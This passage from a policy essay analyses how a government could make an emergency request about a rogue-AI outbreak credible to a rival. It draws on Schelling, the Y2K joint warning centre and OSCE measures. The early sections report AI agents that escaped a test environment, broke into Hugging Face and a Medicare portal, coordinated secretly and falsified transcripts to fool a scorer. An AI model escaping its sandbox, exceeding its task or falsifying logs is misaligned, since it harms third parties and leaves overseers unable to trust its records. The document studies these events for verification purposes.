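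An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how well this kind of evidence works. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then had to show that its agents had acted without orders. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except those of the conference talk and the two final reports, which come from Fortune (2026).

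| Date | Event | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | An AI agent system did it, but nobody knows whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare their records | Nothing more yet |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | OpenAI's models did it during a test |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at a security conference | The agents worked together through a secret message board |
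| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | A detailed account of what the agents did and how they reasoned |

By 16 July Hugging Face's engineers had examined more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools let them do in hours what would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, whose safety filters rejected the attack data, and then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. A Chinese team could analyse evidence this way without showing anything to an American company. Even with this evidence, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, let alone who was directing the model.

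OpenAI and Hugging Face found the answer by matching their records. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have altered the other's records, and the two sets agreed. If Washington and Beijing had both seen the AI, they could use the same method, with one side naming a detail it has not published and the other checking its own logs for it.

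The match showed whose agents were responsible, but an accused party can't use a match to clear itself. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been "an international crisis". American officials would have read the server name in the logs as proof of a Chinese attack.

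To argue that nobody ordered the attack, OpenAI had to open its files. It gave access to two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were originally working on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into practice software through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

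The only customer material the agents reached was five datasets that appear to be connected with such tests, which fits this account. But investigators disagreed about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Neither explanation involves an order from a human, but investigators needed six weeks and full cooperation to get even this far.

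An investigation by outside experts on terms like these would hardly satisfy Beijing. OpenAI supplied all the transcripts, chose the dates they covered, and could redact any non-public information. The investigation covered only seven questions, which the investigators and OpenAI had agreed at the start. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They accepted no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their findings, and I see no sign that they are wrong about the absence of orders.

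### What falsified logs do to logs as evidence

Some of the transcripts were also false. The American broadcaster VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contain such substitutions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Where the investigators could follow the agents' reasoning, it was never about fooling people.

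Treating 7 percent as an error rate and trusting the other 93 would be a mistake, because agents that wanted to deceive a government would leave most of the record alone and change the few lines that mattered. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out. They also relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. Chinese analysts could at least use a different model.

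A dishonest government could also exploit the possibility that the AI had falsified the logs. If Chinese analysts found an entry suggesting that an American officer had given the agents their targets, Washington could reply that the AI had forged it. Washington could blame the AI for gaps in the logs too, and in a real outbreak that explanation might be true.

Logs are still worth having, but their value depends on who could have altered them. Hugging Face's engineers recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them against records from Hugging Face's platform. An agent that falsifies a transcript at OpenAI doesn't thereby change its victim's logs. Beijing should therefore trust its own network records most, then those of companies that neither Washington nor the AI controlled, and American transcripts least.

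Wijk and colleagues also used a check that Chinese analysts could copy. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The results suggested their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity. For a government that hands over only some of its records, a random test is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, although the government could still pass if it had invented both sets of records together.

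Better logging would help if the two governments arranged it in advance. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* lists tamper-proof logging among the safeguards for AI hacking under government authority. One way is for AI companies to compute a fingerprint of their logs every few minutes and send it to an institution in a neutral country. If Washington later handed over the logs, Beijing could recompute the fingerprints and see whether anyone had changed the logs after they were fingerprinted. The method wouldn't catch an agent that falsified a line as the system recorded it, as happened at OpenAI.

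### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia about another of its agents. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach during a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed the Australian agency concerned on 10 September, 29 days later.

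The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the flaw on 14 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company told the government it had needed the time for "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

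OpenAI's email gave the Australians something to check, since it described the flaw and offered supporting evidence. But officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing later in September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Australia's security agencies had also failed to notice the break-in, so they had no investigation of their own to compare with OpenAI's account. Hugging Face, by contrast, had already reconstructed the attack when OpenAI called.

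OpenAI went public one day after matching its records with Hugging Face's. The difference may be partly due to the size of the later review, which covered billions of runs. But Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to find. Companies and governments probably disclose faster when the other side is about to find out anyway, and that pressure would be missing if an outbreak hadn't reached China.

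A delay like this could weaken an emergency request even if the American government were not at fault. If Washington called Beijing an hour after learning of an outbreak that a company had been investigating for a month, Chinese officials would ask why they were hearing about it only now. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. He added that the planned channel would last only if the two sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

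### Whether a deceiver could stage the outbreak

Beijing might verify every item and still suspect a trick, because Washington could have released the agents itself. In that case the malware samples would work, the servers would be infected, and the transcripts could show the agents reasoning as if they were acting alone.

The suspicion is plausible. Just Security treats the deliberate use of such agents as inevitable, and cites reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive hacking. It also describes a presidential memorandum that sets up a programme letting private companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal control. An American model inside a Chinese network could therefore be out of control, acting on government orders, or working for a licensed private company. States have also planted false clues before. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter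 Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

In the earlier calculation, proof of the outbreak raised the chance of sincerity from 0.3 to 0.5 by ruling out the hoaxers. If a quarter of the hoaxers could stage an outbreak, 0.1 of their 0.4 probability would remain, and the chance of sincerity would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If all of them could, it would stay at 0.3. The proof would still help in that case, because it would lower the threshold to 0.73, and Washington would need a further signal with a likelihood ratio of about 6.2 instead of 9.3.

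Faking a rogue AI outbreak would also be dangerous for the government doing it. The government would have to release agents on networks that its own banks and allies use, and it might not be able to stop them. OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June and decided that they needn't stop it, and they did not learn until 20 July that their agents had attacked another company. Keeping the outbreak small could reduce the risk, but it would also weaken the case for drastic measures.

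Beijing can limit what a staged outbreak would achieve by switching off only the machines where its own engineers find the AI. A deceiver would then gain only the shutdown of machines it had already broken into, many of which it could have damaged without asking. If it wanted China's radar network to go down, it would first have to infect that network. It would also have to hand over the traces that let Chinese engineers find its agents, which would use up the tools it had built for the attack.

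This defence fails when the request goes beyond the infected machines. A deceiver could plant one agent in a large data centre and ask Beijing to close the whole building, or infect a few hundred servers across China and ask for the cables to be cut. Chinese engineers would find exactly what Washington had described, but inspecting the infected servers wouldn't tell them whether an honest government would need that much switched off.

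## Admitting observers from the rival state

Chinese engineers can inspect the infected servers in China, but they can't see how the Americans chose everything else on the list. Washington could invite Chinese officials into the room to watch the American analysts choose, question the staff, and telephone Beijing. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote about states tying their own hands, worked out the case for such visitors in 1960.

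### Schelling's surveillance force

In *Arms Control*, Schelling (1960) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each form a Special Surveillance Force. Its members would observe the other country at that country's invitation and report home at once. He worried about crises in which neither government wants war, but each fears that the other is about to strike and so has a reason to strike first. A Soviet officer who could see American bombers parked on their runways might reassure Moscow more than any message from the White House could.

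In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) distinguishes between using inspections to catch the guilty and using them to help the innocent prove their innocence. Catching the guilty is slow, because inspectors become confident only gradually as they search and find nothing. A crisis leaves no time for that, but it also makes an innocent government eager to let inspectors see the truth. The government can show them where its bombers are instead of leaving them to search for hidden ones. Schelling compares this to radar, which may miss a pilot who is trying to evade it but will easily detect one who deliberately flies in front of it.

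For this kind of proof, he required a government to show both that its intentions were good and that its forces couldn't exploit the enemy's restraint. Bombers on the ground meet that standard for at least a few hours. It is harder for an emergency request to meet it, because a rival that switches off its radar links creates a new opening for attack.

The observers also have to be in place before the alarm. Schelling (2005) argues in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, that a government may have no time to choose, brief, transport and train them once a crisis has begun. He wanted some Russians stationed around the United States, within a few hours' travel of wherever they might be useful. One way to get them there was to "overbuild" the inspection system of some other agreement. If a ban on nuclear tests brought inspectors into both countries, for example,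 the two governments should choose the inspectors' numbers, locations and radios partly with a crisis in mind.

Schelling saw several dangers in admitting observers. Observers who know enough to give reassurance may also learn about weaknesses. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a large part of the American bomber force, and thought it much better that the Russians had not known exactly when. Observers who report missile locations also help the enemy aim at them. Urgent messages from a large inspection force could cause false alarms. The calm might also be temporary, since a country can keep extra bombers in the air for only a few days, and an enemy could wait until they came down. He thought governments would have to use those days to negotiate something more lasting.

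Schelling also came close to describing the emergency request itself. He imagined one side in a nuclear war sending an urgent offer to surrender, when even an hour's pause might help whichever side was lying. Believing a false offer would be disastrous, and so would ignoring a real one. He asked, but did not answer, how the losing side could prove that it meant what it said and whether the other side could check.

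*Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin in 1961, makes the wider argument that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, making the arms race cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war comes, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). None of this required trust. Schelling even suspected that two governments could reach a real understanding only if both openly admitted their distrust. If he was right, Washington and Beijing would not need to pretend to be friends.

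### Russian officers in Colorado

Nobody built the surveillance force, and the closest thing to it was a room in Colorado where Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together as 1999 became 2000. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared these would read 00 as 1900. If Russian warning screens went blank or showed an American launch that had not happened, the Russians in Colorado could phone home to say it was a false alarm, as Time's *A Really Fun Way to Spend New Year's Eve* explained.

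| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1998 | Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agree to build a permanent joint warning centre in Russia |
| February 1999 | Russia accepts an American proposal for a temporary centre in Colorado, because the permanent one can't be ready in time |
| Spring 1999 | Russia puts off taking part because of the war in Kosovo |
| September 1999 | The two defence ministers sign a joint statement in Moscow |
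| Late November 1999 | American staff finish testing the equipment |
| Late December 1999 | The Russian officers arrive, and the round-the-clock watch begins on the 30th |

*Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reported Russia's first agreement to the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. The center's first shift began about ten months after that agreement. The war in Kosovo accounts for part of the delay, but preparations still took more than three months after the ministers signed. Defence officials put the cost at about $8 million, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999).

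The room was on the second floor of an office building just inside the gates of Peterson Air Force Base. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* (2000) describes clusters of desks, a large video display, a red telephone on a secure line to Russia, and crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators. The command post under nearby Cheyenne Mountain relayed data to the room from the American radars and heat-sensing satellites that detect rocket launches, so the Russians saw the data without having to work inside the command post.

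Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* notes that nineteen Russian officers were on duty over the New Year, although Moscow and Washington were quarrelling about the war in Chechnya. No false alarm occurred, and the only launches detected were short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya. On the same night, a date error left the Pentagon unable for several hours to use an American ground station that processed spy satellite pictures. The shared screens showed only missile launches, so they did not reveal this failure to the Russians, and it was the kind of temporary weakness that Schelling wanted to hide.

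The episode shows that two governments can put their officers in one room while they are quarrelling about a war. It gives little evidence about whether the officers could have convinced Moscow of anything, because they never had to try. The Washington Times (1999) quoted John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, saying that the Pentagon did not really worry about Russian missiles going off or warning systems giving false reports. The date of the danger was also known years ahead, and nobody asked Russia to switch anything off.

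### Why the permanent centre never opened

In June 2000 Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a memorandum on a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Each country would continuously give the other warning data in nearly real time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News*. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2004 (*US and Russia nukes*) that the American and Russian systems together would detect launches 20 to 70 percent better than either alone, partly because Russia's radars could see launches from the Middle East.

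Officials chose a former school building in Moscow for the centre, but it never opened. The two governments argued about whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would be liable if something went wrong. Later they also disagreed over American plans for missile defence. Leaders revived the project in joint statements but did not get it built.

Officials had no strong reason to settle the tax and liability questions over the Moscow centre by any particular date, even though those questions seem trivial next to nuclear war. They had to finish the Colorado centre by 31 December. Nobody would know in advance when a rogue AI emergency would happen, so a centre for that emergency would probably be more like the Moscow one.

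### Inspections under the Vienna Document

European governments have a standing arrangement, the Vienna Document, for admitting each other's soldiers at short notice. Last updated in 2011, it is a set of confidence-building measures adopted by the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia but not China. It is a political commitment, not a treaty.

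| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | The inspecting state asks at least 36 hours before its team arrives |
| Reply | The host answers within 24 hours |
| Team and length | Up to four inspectors, who stay in the chosen area for up to 48 hours |
| Quota | The host need not accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state |
| Limits | The host may keep inspectors out of sensitive sites, but should keep those sites as few and small as possible |
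| Grounds for calling it off | Events beyond the host's control |

Governments can abuse the last three rules. Friendly states can use up the quota early in the year, and a host can describe almost anything as beyond its control. Early in 2022, while its troops were gathering near Ukraine, Russia cited the pandemic when it refused a Latvian request to inspect an area in western Russia. In February Ukraine used another provision, which requires a state to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Russia gave no explanation and invaded later that month.

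A refusal to admit inspectors is informative but not conclusive, since other states also suspended inspections during the pandemic and did not go on to invade anyone. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the system of inspections and data exchange has barely worked where it matters most. Russia stopped supplying its annual military data in 2023, while many other members continued to inspect each other.

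Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, would like states to apply the document's methods to military AI. He doubts that they will let anyone inspect the software, because a government that revealed its flaws would show rivals where its forces are weak. Experts are also unsure how to test such software reliably, so inspectors might not know what to conclude even if they could see it. He thinks measures for the equipment are more realistic. If a country sends AI-guided drones to its border, its neighbours will care more about why the drones are there than about how well the software works. Because of the war in Ukraine, he does not expect the document to be updated soon.

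A Vienna inspection would be little use in a rogue-AI emergency. Its 36-hour notice is too long for a decision Beijing has to make overnight, and its zone covers Europe and Central Asia but not American territory. Miotto's proposals concern AI in weapons such as tanks and aircraft, and he treats AI with general human-like abilities as hypothetical. Washington and Beijing could still copy the practical details of Vienna inspections, especially the fixed maximum time for a reply and a team small enough to fit in two cars.

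### Where observers would sit

Washington could offer Chinese observers four posts.

| Post | What they could see | What it would tell Beijing | What Washington would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room where analysts compile the list | The evidence for each entry | Whether someone has padded the list | How the US finds infected machines |
| The AI company's offices | Records of the AI's actions, and failed attempts to stop it | Whether the company really lost control | Parts of the model's design |
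| A data centre that Washington says it has shut down | The electricity meter and the network cables | Whether the machines are really off | Very little, if the observers stay outside |
| The operations floor of a military hacking unit | Who is working, and on what | Whether that unit is attacking China | Tools, targets and the faces of its staff |

The fourth post may be the least useful, although it looks closest to Schelling's idea. Schelling suggested that if inspectors could not follow every aircraft, governments might gather their aircraft in a few places where inspectors could watch them. Washington could likewise gather its military hackers in one hall and turn off their computers. But an attack could still come from a few people elsewhere or from code already in place, so observers in the hall would learn little.

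If the power meter at a data centre drops to nearly zero, observers there can tell that the machines are off and not just disconnected, which satellites and network probes can't settle. There is a good precedent for watching from the gate. Under the missile treaty of 1987, up to thirty Soviet inspectors worked outside a rocket factory at Magna, Utah, for some thirteen years. They checked vehicles leaving the plant that were large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no general right to move around inside.

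Observers would help most in the room where analysts compile the list, because they could ask about individual entries. In the earlier example, proof of the outbreak raised Beijing's estimated probability of sincerity to 0.5, but the list could still be padded. Reaching the 0.73 that Beijing needs requires a further likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Suppose 80 percent of sincere governments would admit observers to this room, and 40 percent of governments with padded lists would take the risk. The invitation alone then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the estimate only to 0.67.

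If the observers then notice half of the padded lists, only 20 percent of the governments that send a padded list would both admit observers and go undetected. The ratio doubles to 4, and Beijing's estimate rises to 0.8. The shares are invented, but the calculation shows that the observers don't have to be very good. With these figures, they need to catch only a quarter of the padded lists to give Beijing just enough reason to comply.

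### Showing enough without showing everything

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a host state can protect its secrets during an inspection through a procedure called managed access. The host may cover displays, log off computers and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons. It may also limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a few bad entries on a long list. Suppose the list has 4,000 addresses, and someone in Washington has slipped in 20 that serve Chinese radar stations. If the observers pick 50 addresses at random and ask for the evidence behind each, they have about a 22 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. To reach 90 percent, they would have to check more than 400, which might take all night.

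Officers in Beijing already know which addresses matter to China's defences, so the observers could ask about those, but the Americans would learn from each question which addresses China cares about. The observers could hide the important questions among a larger number of harmless ones, though American analysts would study the whole set afterwards.

Washington has a similar problem with its answers because it can't let the observers see how its spies found a machine. That matters less for machines in China, which Chinese engineers can check themselves. For a machine in another country, Beijing would have to decide whether to accept the entry on trust or leave it off.

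Technology could let observers verify some claims without seeing the secrets behind them. In the late 1990s, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device that would measure a container of nuclear material and show only a green or red light. Inspectors could learn whether the container held weapons plutonium without learning how the weapon worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an equivalent for AI. Some chips can run code in a sealed compartment, so two governments could agree on a test, run it on a secret model, and see only the result. Observers could use this to confirm that the rogue AI matches a model the company admits to having built.

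That method is not ready for a crisis between great powers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could resist a determined government, and they think most ways of verifying agreements about AI need years of further research. They are more hopeful about physical access, where inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, because it can often make up for immature technology. In an emergency, then, Washington would probably have to allow more physical access than it would like.

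The Americans protected their secrets at the Colorado centre by giving the Russians a separate room and selected data. The Russians therefore depended on what the Americans sent, but they could tolerate this because they could phone Moscow and compare it with data from Russia's own radars. Chinese observers would similarly need to compare what they were shown with records from Chinese networks, though there may be little to compare if the AI hasn't reached China.

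### How observers would report home

An observer must be able to contact Beijing before the deadline to be of any use. Schelling wrote that the two governments had to arrange communication before his force could work. The line in Colorado worked both ways, so officers in Russia could also call their colleagues if their own warning system failed.

During a rogue-AI outbreak, the telephone network might be down, or the AI might be listening to it. Observers could fall back on the Chinese embassy, since embassies keep their own equipment for sending coded messages. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy needs the host's consent to run a radio transmitter, so Washington could give that consent years ahead. Observers outside the capital would need portable satellite terminals, and China would have to keep the receiving end running when it cut its other communications links.

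Beijing would also have to know that the voice on the line belonged to its own officer and that the officer was speaking freely. An AI or American intelligence could imitate the officer. The observers should carry code words from home that no American has seen, including one that means they are speaking under duress. They should also call at fixed times. If a call didn't come, Beijing could start reconnecting its systems without waiting to find out why.

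Many of the officers sent as observers would report that they can't be sure, because that risks very little, while wrongly reporting that all is well would ruin their careers and perhaps their country. Beijing could reduce this problem by giving them narrow questions to answer, such as whether the analysts showed evidence for each of thirty named addresses.

### Whom to invite

Washington could invite observers from a neutral country or an international body, either alongside Chinese officials or in their place. It could also invite an independent group that tests AI systems, such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack.

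| Observers | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials | Beijing chose them, and they know which systems matter to China | The Americans will treat them as spies, and they may not understand the AI |
| Neutral third parties | Both governments may tolerate them, and they take home fewer secrets for the rival | Few have the technical skill, and Beijing may not trust their judgment |
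| Independent technical evaluators | They know how AI agents behave and what a faked record might look like | Most work closely with American companies, and they have no authority to speak to a foreign leader |

A neutral observer can still be fooled. In June 1944 a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross visited Theresienstadt, where the Nazis held tens of thousands of Jews. The SS had spent months preparing. They had planted gardens, painted houses and deported thousands of prisoners to Auschwitz to make the place look less crowded. The delegate followed the route his hosts had chosen and wrote a favourable report.

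Chinese officials would know better than independent evaluators which questions to ask, and Beijing would be more likely to act on what they reported. They would probably do best with one or two Chinese engineers, since a diplomat can't judge an address list or a transcript. Independent evaluators could still help by explaining the evidence and noticing when something is missing. But METR's staff needed six days on OpenAI's premises, so even experts can't examine much in one night.

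### Spies, late arrivals and staged scenes

Washington's security services would object that the observers are spies, and they would be right to assume so. Schelling argued that spying is part of the purpose. He recalled that ancient despots deliberately exchanged spies because a spy's report is more convincing than an ambassador's word. A host can limit the harm with escorts and separate rooms, as the Americans did in Colorado. Washington also needn't require a matching invitation from Beijing, since requiring one would only add to the night's negotiations.

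The greater harm might come from what the observers learn about the country's condition. In a real outbreak the American government may have lost hospitals, power stations and perhaps military networks, and Chinese officers in its main crisis centre could tell Beijing which ones. Schelling's hurricane example raises the same problem. A sincere government would want to limit the observers to evidence about the list, so it might refuse to let them into the crisis centre even though its request was honest.

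Late arrival is a harder problem. A flight from Beijing to Washington takes about fourteen hours, and the AI may have grounded the airlines. On the first night, the only possible observers are people already in the United States, which in practice means the staff of the Chinese embassy and consulates. Northern Virginia, within an hour's drive of the embassy, has one of the largest concentrations of data centres in the world, so someone could be reading a meter there before midnight. But few of the embassy's staff could make sense of a malware report.

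If no suitable observer can arrive in time, the invitation adds no credibility, because a deceiver could make it without risk. Beijing could change that by permanently posting a few engineers to its embassy, and Washington would have to grant them visas knowing why they were there. Observers who fly in would arrive on the second day, but they could still help Beijing decide whether to keep its systems off, since American intentions may have changed by then.

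Staging a convincing scene in a few hours would be difficult, but a deceiver that had planned its attack for months could rehearse one. The Chinese could make this harder by choosing the rooms themselves at the last minute and questioning junior staff separately. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower protection highly because both can test almost any claim and have a long record of use.

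A deceiver may not need to stage anything, because observers can watch real work while the deception happens elsewhere. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at one of the same sites. In Washington, the analysts in the room with the observers might be honest and not know that a few officers upstairs plan to add radar links to the list before it goes to Beijing.

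The observers could guard against a padded list by reading the final version to Beijing themselves, line by line or as a fingerprint of the file, after the analysts had explained it. Chinese officials would then refuse any entry the observers had not seen. A deceiver would have to corrupt the evidence in front of the observers, who were there to question it, or abandon the padded list and attack in some way they couldn't see.

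## Confidence-building measures agreed before the emergency

Observers who want to read Beijing a list of addresses need someone there to answer the line, recognise the caller and wake the officials who decide. Governments have to arrange this in advance, largely through confidence-building measures (CBMs).

### What a routine can prove

Confidence-building measures are routine, mutual and agreed in calm times, whereas a costly signal is usually one government's act during a crisis. Using the official hotline shows that a call is authentic, but it is almost no evidence that the caller is sincere (a likelihood ratio of about 1), because a deceiver would use the hotline too.

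In the earlier example, Beijing put 0.9 on the call being authentic, so a perfect line raised the chance that all three conditions held only from 0.36 to 0.40. That 0.9 suits an ordinary night, but if the AI has spent hours imitating officials on the telephone, Beijing may put no more than 0.5 on any call being genuine. The chance that all three hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, and a line that the AI can't compromise would double it to 0.40.

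Over several years, CBMs might also help Beijing a little in judging Washington's sincerity, by giving it some of the experience that the employer in Spence's model gets from repeated hiring. If Washington regularly reported small AI incidents and Chinese engineers found the reports accurate, Beijing would have a record to judge by. Beijing could learn more from that record about American competence than about American intentions, because a government planning one big lie would also report small incidents honestly to preserve its credibility.

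### Proving who is calling

The hotline that carried Johnson's message about the Liberty in 1967 let two enemies authenticate messages without trusting each other. Each government prepared the encryption tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital, so neither had to reveal its secret methods. The operators also exchanged test messages around the clock, and the Americans often sent passages from literature.

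Washington and Beijing could do something similar with digital signatures. Their officials would meet and exchange public keys, which let the holder check a signature but not forge one. Each government would keep its private key, which makes the signatures, on a machine that is never connected to a network. When a request arrived, Beijing would send back a random number, and Washington would sign that number together with the request. An AI couldn't reuse an older message it had recorded, because that message would contain the wrong number, and changing even one address in the request's list would invalidate the signature.

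The procedure proves only that someone with access to the American key signed the list. That person might lack the president's approval, so the two governments could require two signatures from different offices. Signatures cannot prevent an official whom the AI has deceived from signing a false list in good faith.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks before, but the notice didn't reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw something that might have been a missile from an American submarine and raised the alarm. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment for authorising a launch, for the first time. The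 rocket came down near Spitsbergen, well away from Russia.

Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, and Yeltsin, whose army was struggling in Chechnya, had reasons to make the episode sound dramatic. But nobody disputes that the warning failed to reach the soldiers who needed it, even though it was authentic, sincere and accurate, and officials had received it weeks early.

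If a warning has to pass through five people at night, and each has a 0.9 probability of passing it on correctly and in time, the probability that it gets through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A second, independent route of the same reliability would raise the probability that the warning arrives to about 0.83. However, two routes are rarely independent, because the same holiday or network failure can stop both.

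The sender needs an answer from the people who will act on the message, or at least from someone who has spoken to them. If the Russian foreign ministry had confirmed receipt, Oslo still would not have known whether the radar crews had been told. In an emergency request, the people who must act might be the engineers who run a Chinese exchange point and the air defence officers who will see American traffic vanish at 02:15 and need to know why. OpenAI's unread email to Australia about the Medicare breach is a smaller example of the same failure.

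### What the OSCE states agreed

Washington and Moscow have both accepted one set of CBMs for cyberspace. In April 2012 the OSCE states agreed to draft measures to reduce the risk of cyber incidents leading to misperception and conflict. A working group with an American chair wrote them. The states adopted eleven in Decision 1106 in December 2013 and five more in Decision 1202 in March 2016. The full text is in the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016). Five of the sixteen measures bear directly on an emergency.

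| Measure | What the states agreed | Use in an emergency | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2013) | To hold consultations that reduce misperception and tension | A way to ask about a sudden outage or attack | A deadline for replying |
| 8 (2013) | To name a contact point and share details of the bodies that handle cyber incidents | The requester knows whom to call | A duty to answer at night |
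| 13 (2016) | To run activities for officials that support protected communication channels | Might lead to a secure line | The line itself |
| 15 (2016) | To encourage cooperation among authorities that protect critical infrastructure | The closest thing to a joint plan for an outbreak | An agreed procedure |
| 16 (2016) | To encourage the reporting of software flaws and share remedies | Both sides can close holes that the AI uses | A duty to report any particular flaw |

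The measures are weakly worded, and fourteen of the sixteen contain "voluntary", "voluntarily" or "on a voluntary basis". The two exceptions, measures 5 and 11, concern using the OSCE for dialogue and sending experts to at least three meetings a year. A state could therefore ignore every request for consultation and still claim that it had kept its commitments.

Measure 8 is the firmest of the five because its opening sentence, which commits each state to naming a contact point, omits the word "voluntarily". States are supposed to update their contact details every year and report changes within thirty days, so details could be up to thirty days out of date even if every state complied. The measure also encourages states to set up rapid communication at policy level, so that concerns can reach national security officials. An emergency request would need this channel much more than it would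 need a technical contact.

Under Measure 13, states promise to hold events for officials who might one day support a channel, but the measure doesn't create one. The events are also meant to clarify the "technical, legal and diplomatic mechanisms to address ICT-related requests" (ICT, or information and communication technologies, is the OSCE's term for what Americans call cyber). If the states had done this thoroughly, a Russian official who received an emergency request would already know which ministry could order a network shutdown and under which law.

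Measure 15 suggests that states develop shared responses to common problems, including crisis management procedures for widespread disruption of critical infrastructure, and that they classify incidents by scale and seriousness. If two governments used the same scale and one reported an incident at the scale's highest level, the other would know roughly what that meant. The measure leaves all of this to regional groups of states that want to take it up.

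Jaisha Wray, a US State Department official, sorted confidence-building measures into three types at a briefing published as the Helsinki Commission's *Building Cyber Confidence Between Adversaries* (2017). States share information about policies through transparency measures, manage incidents together through cooperative measures, and restrain themselves through stability measures. She said the OSCE set contained no stability measures. So it includes no promise not to attack a neighbour that lowers its defences, which is the promise a rival would most want before granting an emergency request.

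### How Russia presented its part

When Russia joined the consensus in 2013, it attached an interpretative statement, which is recorded in the OSCE's *Journal of the 975th Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council*. Russia committed to applying the measures in line with non-interference in states' internal affairs, states' equality in governing the internet, and each state's sovereign right to govern the internet within its own national information space. The statement also mentioned international law and human rights.

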